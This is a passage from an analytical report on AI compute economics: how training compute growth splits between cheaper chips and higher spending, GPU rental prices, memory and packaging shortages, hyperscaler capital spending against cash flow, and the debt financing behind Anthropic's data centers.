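Estimates of recent training compute are the weakest part of these calculations. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely disclose how much they use, and few of their frontier models have had reliable public estimates since early 2025. Epoch AI's table of notable models up to September 2025 includes two from February 2025 with estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The only later model above that level is xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 are missing. An Epoch AI summary from the second half of 2026 still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

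If training compute kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run of November 2026 would have taken about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times as much as Grok 4. No public estimate confirms a run of that size. Models missing from the public estimates could lie above or below the trend, so the fivefold rate is more reliable for the years up to early 2025 than for 2026.

In the table, GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, so compute grew about 1,600-fold in the five years to Grok 4, or 4.2-fold a year. GPT-3 used nearly three times as much compute as any earlier run in the table, which makes the growth after it look slower, and two models are too few to establish a trend. Still, 4-fold a year is a reasonable alternative to 5-fold, and it is the lower end of Epoch AI's interval.

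### How far the shares can move

The next table shows the shares recalculated for different growth rates. Spending growth is whatever is needed to explain the growth in compute, given the growth in price-performance. A price-performance factor of 1.3 corresponds to the older estimate of about 30% a year.

| Compute, yearly factor | Price-performance, yearly factor | Implied spending, yearly factor | Share from cheaper chips | Share from spending |
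|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.49 | 3.4 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 1.49 | 2.7 | 29% | 71% |
| 5 | 1.30 | 3.8 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 1.30 | 3.1 | 19% | 81% |
| 6 | 1.30 | 4.6 | 15% | 85% |

The first row gives 25% instead of 24% because it uses compute growth of exactly 5, while the dashboard's cost and price-performance figures multiply to 5.2.

How much more compute a flat budget buys each year depends only on the rate of price-performance improvement. At a factor of 1.49 a year, it buys 49% more, whether frontier training compute grows fourfold or fivefold. Slower compute growth does raise the share of growth that comes from cheaper chips, but that share is more sensitive to uncertainty about the price-performance rate. Lowering that rate from 1.49 to 1.3 cuts the share by about a third, while lowering compute growth from 5 to 4 raises it by only about a sixth.

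## How investment and chip supply affect each other

Chips keep improving because chip makers spend heavily on new designs and factories, and that money comes from the companies that buy chips. A forecast that holds investment flat but leaves the hardware trend unchanged leaves out this link. If buyers spent less than chip makers had planned for, unsold chips would make computing cheaper at first, but chip makers would then have less money to develop the next generation and fewer orders for it.

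### What chip sales pay for

Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026 was $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after product costs, was 74.8%. That left about $87 billion for research, new designs, other expenses and profit.

Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and to buy the machines that print the circuits on its chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

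Money also flows from Nvidia to its customers. Observer puts Nvidia's maximum exposure from guarantees at $118 billion, of which up to $105 billion is for one campus in Ohio where OpenAI plans to lease space. Another $32 billion in agreements depends on whether neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, can find financing and get their equipment running. Nvidia had paid nothing on its guarantees by late October, but in a downturn it could lose sales and owe money on them at the same time.

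### Volume and unit cost

Designing a chip costs the same whether the maker sells a hundred thousand or ten million. A $5 billion design would add $5,000 to the cost of each chip if the maker sold a million, but only $1,000 if it sold five million.

Manufacturing also gets cheaper with experience, partly because a larger share of the chips on each wafer work. Economists often describe this with a learning curve:

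unit cost = starting cost × (cumulative output ÷ starting cumulative output)^(−*b*)

Each time cumulative output (the number of units ever made) doubles, the unit cost falls by the same percentage, which is 10% when *b* = 0.152.

Suppose yearly output has long doubled every year. If it keeps doubling, cumulative output also doubles every year, and the unit cost falls by 41% over the next five years. If yearly output instead stops growing, cumulative output rises only 3.5-fold in those five years, and the unit cost falls by 17%. The difference amounts to about 7% a year, enough to reduce a 49% yearly gain in price-performance to about 39%.

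The 10% rate is assumed and could be too high or too low for AI chips. Some of the learning must also be repeated for each new design. But the 49% figure comes from years when sales grew rapidly, so it already includes whatever higher volume contributed. On a flat budget, the number of chips sold would grow only as fast as their price fell.

### The rental price of one unchanged chip

An H100 does the same arithmetic today as when Nvidia launched it in 2022, so changes in its rental price come from the market rather than better hardware. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers and buyers each month. The table uses figures for one-year contracts from its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, and the range covers the middle half of prices.

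| Period | Rent, $ per chip-hour | Midpoint | Computing per dollar, first half of 2023 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | 3.05 | 1.00 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 2.35 | 1.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.00 | 1.53 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 | 1.30 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 | 1.27 |

A developer renting H100s on a fixed budget got 79% more computing in October 2025 than in early 2023. Five months later, the same budget bought 28% less than in October. If rents for newer chips rose as much, a 49% yearly gain in computing per dollar would shrink to about 8%.

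Short-term rents peaked much higher. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* describes prices that started at about $4.70 an hour and passed $8 as startups rushed to train models and impress investors. Buyers with one-year contracts paid much less, typically with a quarter up front. A forecaster who compares the $8 peak with a later contract price would greatly overstate the fall in computing prices.

More recent H100 rental prices also depend on the measure. In mid-October 2026, an index of neocloud transactions was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74 an hour and a utilization of 0.4, $100 million buys about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 7 × 10^25 at $2.

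Sources disagree on whether rents rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* cites Chinese industry sources who described a smaller increase. SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite index that combines contract prices with cloud providers' prices, and it fell slightly, from $2.84 in October to $2.80 in March.

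The way providers sell short-term capacity explains part of this difference. They usually keep the hourly price fixed for long periods, so a shortage first shows up as a lack of available chips. On-demand H100s were sold out from February. One-year contracts are a better guide to what developers pay, because most rental spending goes through longer contracts. SemiAnalysis has a stake in this market because it also arranges some of the deals.

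### Why an old chip became more expensive

Before late 2025, most people in the market expected H100 rents to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips spread. A newer chip normally limits the rent on an older one. If the newer chip does 2.5 times as much work and rents for $5 an hour, nobody should pay more than $2 an hour for the older one. But this limit holds only if customers can get the newer chip. By March 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

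Demand had risen sharply. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in a single quarter, largely because of its coding agents. Open-weight models and image and video generators also needed more chips. SemiAnalysis argues that if users earn five to ten times what they spend on AI tools, rents can rise a long way before demand falls. The firm's estimate of that return is rough and draws on its own use of the tools, but even a much lower return would let customers pay more for an old chip.

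The supply of servers shrank when it needed to grow. Contract prices for DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers, were heading toward five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud operators delayed or dropped projects because they expected lower returns. With fewer new servers available, rents for existing ones rose. AI laboratories also renewed their leases on older chips instead of returning them to the market, and neoclouds hurried to buy hardware before prices rose further.

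Rents also rose for chips other than the H100. Between January and the autumn of 2026, they rose 35% for the H100 and 120% for the newer B200, and even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that AI services got cheaper per token while chip rents rose. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May, while customers renewing rentals of H100-generation chips paid up to twice their original rate. Token prices can fall while rents rise if better software and models let each chip produce more tokens per hour.

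### Packaging and memory

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the logic dies and joins them to the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a process called CoWoS. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. A shortage of any component limits how many finished chips reach customers.

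Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's supply of both CoWoS and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Phones and personal computers also use advanced logic, so AI companies can get more of it by outbidding the makers of those devices. But AI companies already use most of the HBM and CoWoS, so they can mostly outbid only each other for these, and higher spending raises prices until suppliers add capacity.

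CoWoS packaging limited chip supply more than high-bandwidth memory (HBM) did in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC raised its CoWoS capacity from about 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and HBM became the main bottleneck. US export controls cut off Chinese buyers, which freed some supply, but American demand grew faster. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of HBM, more than twice as much as the H200.

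Epoch AI's estimate that HBM's share of component costs rose from 52% to 63% is uncertain. Its ranges are 48–56% for early 2024 and 60–67% for the end of 2025 when only memory costs vary, but the ranges overlap when all component costs vary to their extremes. Total component spending grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Part of this money bought more memory per chip, so the higher share doesn't measure a rise in memory prices.

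Rental prices suggest that memory is especially valuable. The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in its memory, but its rental price rose 160% in 2026, while the H100's rose 35%. The comparison is rough because different customers may rent the two chips.

The shortage has slowed the growth in AI chip supply but not stopped it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing faster in 2023. Epoch AI expects memory to remain a bottleneck through 2027 and advanced logic to become a more serious one as AI chips move to TSMC's newer 3-nanometer process.

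### Higher prices and supplier margins

Companies' budgets confirm that shortages have made new systems more expensive. Microsoft's $190 billion outlook for capital expenditure includes about $25 billion for higher component prices, according to *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026). The same purchases would otherwise have cost about $165 billion, so the higher prices add about 15%. Meta raised its 2026 range by $10 billion, citing the same reason. Prices are unlikely to ease in 2027 because memory is expected to remain short, but how much systems will cost then is unclear.

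Chip makers' margins are another part of the price:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a margin of 75%, a chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for $40,000. If competition or weak demand cut the margin to 50%, the price would fall to $20,000 and price-performance would double without any improvement in the chip. That gain equals 1.7 years of progress at 49% a year. Removing the margin would add another 1.7 years' worth, but would leave the chip maker nothing for research.

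Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter after October 2026 as shipments of its new Rubin chips grow. Its customers may gain nothing from this, because a margin can fall when production costs rise, not only when prices fall. A forecaster also needs to look at prices to tell whether a supplier is giving up profit.

### How long new supply takes

Higher prices encourage suppliers to expand, but new capacity takes time. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how the delay between planning a project and using it grows with a laboratory's investment in computing.

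| Main constraint | Investment in computing | Lead time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

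Lead times are estimated to grow by roughly one year for every tenfold increase in investment. Epoch AI argued that investors who are unsure of the returns would expand in steps, checking the results of each before paying for the next, so longer lead times would slow the expansion. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing, and its spending was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the accumulated delays to push this to around 2035.

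The one-year figure is uncertain. The same analysis later gives eight months per tenfold increase as its central estimate and four months as plausible. The table also combines different kinds of delay, and much of the increase in delay comes from the last row, the new factory.

xAI finished its Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, although similar projects typically take one to two years. Larger sites have taken longer. The developer Crusoe planned to bring its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began, which is at the short end of the table's range for very large sites. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, had an expected lead time of four to five years. Colossus is good evidence that a determined company can shorten construction, but it still has to wait if memory makers have no chips to sell.

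Investors also don't always wait for results. AI laboratories sign rental contracts for four or five years, often before the data center is ready, and neoclouds use these contracts to borrow money for construction. This weakens the step-by-step part of Epoch AI's argument, because the next project can begin before the last one has earned anything.

The predicted slowdown had not clearly arrived by late 2026. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's spending grew threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the original argument. But the table's longest delays apply to investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, so this is a test of only the early steps.

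### If investment fell

Long lead times can also turn a shortage into a glut. Factories and data centers ordered during a boom would keep opening for a year or more after demand weakened. Owners of finished data centers have already spent most of the money, so they would accept almost any rent that covered their running costs.

Rents could fall a long way before owners switched chips off, because running them is a small share of costs. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build, or $6.3 billion a year spread over six years. Running it adds $0.9 billion a year, about an eighth of the total annual cost. In a severe glut, a laboratory with a flat budget might therefore get several times as much computing.

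The field as a whole could not gain as much, because low rents don't increase the number of chips. Once idle chips were back in use, one laboratory could get more computing only if another used less.

If all chip sales stopped, total computing power could hold roughly steady for about four years. This assumes that chips last six years and that the computing power sold had been growing 2.5-fold a year. Most of the stock would be less than two years old when sales stopped, so only 6% of it would retire within three years and 16% within four, but 40% would be gone after five years and all of it after six.

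If a laboratory's stock of chips stopped growing, giving its largest training run a bigger share of them would not sustain growth for long. Raising that share from a tenth to the whole would increase the run's compute tenfold, which equals only 1.4 years of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year.

If investment fell, chip development would probably slow later than chip sales, because work on the next designs is already under way. In November 2026, Nvidia announced a version of Rubin for scientific computing that it expects to sell in 2028. This gap suggests that improved chips could keep arriving for about two years after investment fell, though a severe fall might lead companies to cancel some of them.

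Chip makers' profits would shrink faster than their sales. If Nvidia sold half as many chips at two-thirds of the current price, with the same cost per chip, its revenue would fall by 67% and its gross profit by 72%. It would still have about $24 billion a quarter, so it could probably keep designing chips. Investment in factories looks more vulnerable, since a memory maker with unsold stock has little reason to build another production line.

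Total investment kept rising and paying for new chips while H100 rents fell from 2023 to 2025, so that fall doesn't test this case. Rents showed signs of falling again in late 2026. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX had cut rents for small Blackwell clusters by 20% to 35%, and that Anthropic had decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering the H200s at around $5 an hour, when the market price was $6.53. One company's price cuts are weak evidence of a glut, especially since the Blackwell cuts only brought rents closer to what SpaceX's largest customers already paid.

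A forecast of falling investment should therefore allow for a temporary drop in the price of computing and then, after about two years, slower improvement in new chips. Applying a constant 49% a year would probably understate how much computing a renter can buy at first and overstate it later.

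## How long spending on compute can keep growing

Higher spending explains about three-quarters of the growth in training compute, so forecasters have to estimate when that spending will stop rising. The results of earlier forecasts show which inputs matter most.

### Four earlier forecasts

In 2018, OpenAI expected training compute to keep growing tenfold a year for perhaps several more years. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) replied that this growth would become unaffordable within 3.5 to 10 years. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which used the brain and evolution to estimate how much computation advanced AI would need, projected spending for the rest of the century. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), predicted that the tenfold annual growth would end within two to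 three years.

| Forecast | Assumed spending limit | Date implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | World hardware budget, $1 trillion a year | None given | Growth had slowed by 2020 |
| Carey, 2018 | $20 billion for a company, $200 billion for the US government | 2022–2023 and 2023–2024 | GPT-4 cost about $40 million in 2023 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 1% of the largest economy's GDP | Around 2040 | Costs have risen faster than forecast |
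| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | All of US GDP, as an outer bound | June 2026 to May 2027 | The tenfold trend broke years earlier |

The basic calculation is still useful:

years left = log(spending limit ÷ current cost) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of cost)

Carey started from the cost of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which was about $10 million including the experiments before the final run. Because chips got cheaper much more slowly than compute grew, he estimated that costs rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He set the limit for a company at about what Amazon or Google spent on research and development, which was 2,000 times the starting cost. Costs would reach that limit after 3.3 tenfold increases, or roughly four years. He set the limit for a government at 1% of US GDP, comparable to peak spending on the Manhattan Project, and costs would reach it only a little over a year later.

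Lohn and Musser estimated the cost of the same trend at Google's cloud prices. A single training run would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and, as a share of GDP, more than one year of the Apollo program by October 2024. Its cost would have passed US GDP in June 2026. Even if computing per dollar doubled every two years, that would have happened only 11 months later, in May 2027.

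The trend ended long before any developer reached these limits. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date. By Carey's figure, GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had more than two years earlier. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was a plausible cost for GPT-3, so a lack of money did not cause the slowdown. Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025, used about a thousandth of the compute that the old trend implied for that year.

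The main error was therefore in the compute trend, which OpenAI had fitted to years when researchers went from a few graphics cards to large clusters. They could not repeat that change at the same speed. Hardware prices mattered little. Carey's limit on company spending was too low, since Alphabet alone now spends more than twice that limit on capital investment in a single quarter, but a higher limit would not have corrected the growth rate.

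Lohn and Musser were right that the tenfold trend would break, but slower growth has continued for years since. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing, but training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year. In *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, Cottier and Rahman (2024) estimated that the cost of training the largest models was growing about 2.8-fold a year.

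Cotra's main error was to underestimate how fast investment would grow. She assumed that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars, and that spending would then double every two years until it neared 1% of GDP. The starting level was reasonable. Grok 4's compute would have cost about $0.5 billion to $1 billion at 40% utilization and $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, the prices Epoch AI has used to estimate the cost of OpenAI's training runs. But spending that doubles every two years grows only 41% a year, while actual costs have roughly tripled each year.

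Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* projected that the cost of the largest training run would pass $233 billion, then about 1% of US GDP, in 2040, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062. From $0.7 billion in mid-2025, costs would reach that level in early 2030 if they grew 3.5-fold a year, and in early 2031 if they grew 2.8-fold. Unless growth slows soon, training costs will reach $233 billion before 2033, the start of the interval.

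### Capital spending has overtaken cash flow

The hyperscalers, companies that run the largest cloud data centers, lead the AI buildout. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure (capex) at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests, grew about 23% a year over the same period. On these trends, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The companies would then have to spend savings, borrow or sell shares to keep raising capex.

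Cash capex overtook operating cash flow in the projected quarter. CFi.CN's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026) ("AI infrastructure rush drives up capital spending"), a Chinese financial news report, puts four cloud companies' cash capex that quarter at 108% above a year earlier and their operating cash flow at only 10.4% above. Their combined free cash flow, the difference between the two, was −$25 billion. That total leaves out Oracle, whose free cash flow was already negative.

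Fitzgerald (*Follow the CAPEX*, 2026) found negative free cash flow at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Those three and Microsoft together still had $62 billion of free cash flow over the previous twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Combining his figures with the Chinese report's growth rates gives about $202 billion of cash capex and $177 billion of operating cash flow for the quarter.

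A single quarter can exaggerate the problem. Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter, and Alphabet's free cash flow of −$9.1 billion included a European fine and the cost of stocking AI systems for sale. Still, Epoch AI's trends had implied that capital spending would exceed operating cash flow in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta, and both companies reached that point sooner.

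The five companies have so far covered the gap with outside money. According to FactSet (2026), new debt rose from 9% of their capex in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the year to mid-2026. Alphabet raised $84.75 billion by selling shares, although $40 billion of that was mainly to cover taxes on employees' stock awards. The companies also had about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that did not yet appear as debts on their balance sheets.

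Four of the five companies can borrow more, because their total debt is about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, or less. Oracle is the exception. Its capex reached 174% of operating cash flow in fiscal 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026), and the rating agency S&P has cut its credit rating to one notch above junk.

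The next table shows how quickly borrowing would have to grow if both trends continued. It starts with capex and operating cash flow both at $700 billion a year.

| Years after the crossing | Capex, $ billion | Operating cash flow, $ billion | Gap, $ billion | Gap as share of capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 700 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1,190 | 861 | 329 | 28% |
| 2 | 2,023 | 1,059 | 964 | 48% |
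| 3 | 3,439 | 1,303 | 2,136 | 62% |

In the second year, the companies would have to raise more than their current debt of about $700 billion. Spending growth of 70% a year therefore looks affordable for another year or two, but not much longer unless cash flow grows faster.

Most analysts expect growth in capital spending to slow. In estimates collected by FactSet, spending rises from more than $690 billion in fiscal 2026 to more than $900 billion in fiscal 2028, or about 14% a year. Such estimates have been too low before. The Next Web reports that Wall Street's estimate of 2026 spending rose from $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies he follows will likely spend $1 trillion in 2027, about 37% more than they plan to spend in 2026.

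The gap would remain large even with slower growth. Analysts expect yearly capex at the five hyperscalers to rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027 and operating cash flow by $340 billion, or $1.57 of extra capex for each extra dollar of operating cash flow. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a London research firm projects a $600 billion gap.

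### What the laboratories spend

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so they pay for data centers over several years instead of all at once. Anthropic spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, and reports suggested it would spend $6 billion in the second. By the third quarter, its quarterly spending was nearly $10 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

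Epoch AI found that spending on compute was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. At those rates, OpenAI would spend $450 billion in 2028, and Anthropic's spending would reach $640 billion a year by the third quarter of 2028. Together they would pay more in rent that year than analysts expect all five hyperscalers to invest. A year's rent covers only part of the hardware's price, so the hardware they rent would have cost several times as much. Their spending therefore can't keep growing this fast much beyond 2028, and its growth will probably slow earlier, unless total investment grows far more than analysts expect.

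### How lenders paid for Anthropic's buildout

An AI lab can secure more compute than it could buy with its own cash. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centers. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the buildout. About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of systems built around Google's TPUs, and $15.2 billion for data centers.

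The chip financing works as follows:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the TPU systems for five years.
2. A company created for this deal, called a special-purpose company, borrows $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that Apollo manages.
3. The special-purpose company buys the systems in about 16 stages and leases them to Anthropic. Because it borrows as they arrive, its debt stays roughly in line with the equipment it owns.
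4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If the payments stop, the systems serve as collateral.
5. Broadcom, which benefits when companies install more TPU systems, guarantees much of the debt. It supplies no money at the start.

The order of repayment determines who bears a loss. The special-purpose company repays its $30 billion of senior debt first, and Broadcom guarantees that debt. The other $4.5 billion is junior debt with no guarantee. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while the special-purpose company still owed the full $34.5 billion, and the used systems sold for $15 billion. The senior lenders would get all of that, Broadcom would cover their remaining $15 billion, and the junior lenders would get nothing. If the systems sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the junior lenders would recover $2 billion. Broadcom's reported maximum exposure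 is $29 billion.

The largest part of the senior debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the junior debt pays 8.5%. At 8.5%, the interest on that $24 billion would be $660 million a year higher. That difference overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the senior lenders are also repaid first.

Project companies borrowed to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity at five sites. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the finished buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and its rent repays the lenders. Google guarantees part of the rent. If Fluidstack misses rent at the Lake Mariner site, for example, Google can either pay it and take over the lease or pay a termination fee that goes toward the debt. The site's developer, TeraWulf, bears the construction risk. Lenders charged 7.75% interest there, which suggests they saw considerable risk despite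 Google's guarantee.

Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. Investors committed much of the money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, which supports his conclusion. If the lease repays all the chip debt over five years, it costs Anthropic about $7 billion a year before interest. That was more than three-quarters of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 but 15% by May 2026, when annualized revenue had passed $47 billion.

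It is less certain that suppliers can keep guaranteeing the debt as it grows. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028. At roughly the first deal's cost per gigawatt, the chips would require about $690 billion of debt, and suppliers would have to guarantee about $600 billion of it to cover the same share. Later deals may need less support if Anthropic builds a record of paying on time. But a fall in demand for AI could stop the lease payments and lower the chips' resale value at the same time, which is when Broadcom would owe the most under its guarantees.

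### When total spending would have to double

Josh You argues in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the leading laboratories can expand their computing faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Once that share can't rise any further, their computing can grow only as fast as total computing capacity.

You argues that fourfold yearly growth in compute would then require capex to more than double every year, even with better chips. If price-performance improves 49% a year, spending has to grow 2.7-fold each year (4 ÷ 1.49). If it improves 30%, spending has to grow 3.1-fold. You starts from perhaps $1 trillion of AI capex in 2027. The table extends that to 2030, assuming the 49% improvement, and compares spending with a world economy of about $110 trillion.

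| Yearly growth in capex | Growth in new computing | Capex in 2030, $ trillion | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 1.8-fold | 1.9 | 1.7% |
| 70% | 2.5-fold | 4.9 | 4.5% |
| 100% | 3.0-fold | 8.0 | 7% |
| 168% | 4.0-fold | 19 | 18% |

In the last row, spending on AI hardware and data centers would reach nearly a fifth of today's world output within three years. You concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

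Hutcheson's and You's arguments are compatible because they cover different periods and different pools of money. Hutcheson shows that lenders will fund one fast-growing laboratory now, while total spending is large compared with any single deal. You's argument applies once the leading laboratories make up most of the industry, which could be around 2029. A reasonable forecast would have laboratory spending grow about threefold a year into 2027 or 2028, then slow toward the growth rate of total capex. A forecast that keeps threefold or fourfold annual growth into the 2030s needs to include the economic boom that would pay for it.

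### What revenue would have to do

Loans can bring spending forward, but companies eventually have to repay them with revenue from customers. A rough calculation shows how much revenue $1 trillion of new AI data centers would need each year. At Alphabet, about 65% of recent spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which last six years. The other 35% went to data centers, which last longer. The calculation assumes they last 20 years on average.

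| Yearly cost of $1 trillion in new data centers | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Servers and networking, $650 billion over 6 years | 108 |
| Buildings, $350 billion over 20 years | 18 |
| Running costs, at 2.4% of the purchase price | 24 |
| Return to lenders and investors, assumed at 8% | 80 |
| Total | 230 |

If companies invested $1 trillion every year, annual revenue from this computing would have to rise by about $230 billion each year until they began retiring the oldest equipment. If investment started at $1 trillion and doubled each year, annual revenue would have to rise by about $230 billion for the first year's data centers, then another $460 billion for the second year's and $920 billion for the third year's.

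The $230 billion figure depends on how long chips last. Some investors, including Michael Burry, argue that they last only three or four years. If servers last three years, the figure rises to about $340 billion. FactSet notes that older chips still rent and resell at high prices, which supports assuming a longer life for now, although those prices partly reflect the current shortage.

This revenue can come from renting out computing power or from a company's own products, such as better-targeted advertising. Adding a laboratory's sales to the rent it pays its cloud provider would count the customers' money twice.

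The laboratories' revenue has kept up with compute spending better than the hyperscalers' cash flow has. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's revenue had grown sevenfold a year since July 2025, faster than its compute spending. OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.4-fold a year since it reached $1 billion, only slightly faster than its compute spending. OpenAI passed $25 billion of annualized revenue in February 2026. If its revenue kept growing 3.4-fold a year, it would bring in roughly $40 billion in 2026, less than the $50 billion it plans to spend on compute, so it would need outside money even before paying its staff.

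OpenAI's revenue has to keep tripling each year, and Anthropic's has to keep quadrupling, to keep up with their compute spending. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow from $47 billion in May 2026 to about $750 billion two years later. Epoch AI cautions that growth this fast often slows as companies get larger. Slower revenue growth would not stop the spending immediately, but the companies would have to rely more on lenders, shareholders and suppliers.

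The hyperscalers have a more gradual target. If their capital spending rises 37% in 2027, their operating cash flow must also rise 37% to cover the same share of it. In the third quarter of 2026, it rose only 10.4%. Sales grew faster, with combined revenue at the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud businesses up 55.7% in the same quarter. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes its cloud business can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. New data centers earn nothing until they open, so cash flow could catch up later if customers fill them.

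### Which figures would turn first

The terms on which companies raise money are likely to change first, because investors can react within days. Investors ordered 2.5 times as many bonds as Amazon offered in a recent $25 billion issue, down from 3.2 times in March. Meta's shares fell 7% after it raised the lower end of its spending plan and reported negative free cash flow (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, so the fall reflected doubts about returns rather than a shortage of money. The interest rate on debt that no supplier guarantees, such as the 8.5% in Anthropic's deal, is an especially useful measure of lenders' confidence in the laboratories.

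Companies usually announce next year's capex before they spend it, but a forecaster has to check the reason for any change to the plan. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, which is evidence of a supply shortage rather than weak demand. A cut that management attributed to low use of existing data centers would be a much stronger warning that spending growth will slow.

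Reported capex would start to fall only some time after companies decided to cut back, because they have already committed to future spending. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of the third quarter of 2026, along with $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Companies would also keep spending on projects they had already started, since these take a long time to build.

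The change would probably appear last in training compute, because laboratories can move chips from other work to their biggest runs, and there are few outside estimates of how much compute those runs use.

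## Projecting compute on a flat budget

On a flat budget, training compute keeps growing but takes several times as long to reach any given level. The delay depends on whether the forecast covers individual training runs or the world's stock of chips. Developers pay for each run separately, but chips keep working for years after purchase, so the stock can grow faster than yearly purchases for a while.

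### A single training run

The calculation for spending limits also gives the time that training compute takes to reach a target:

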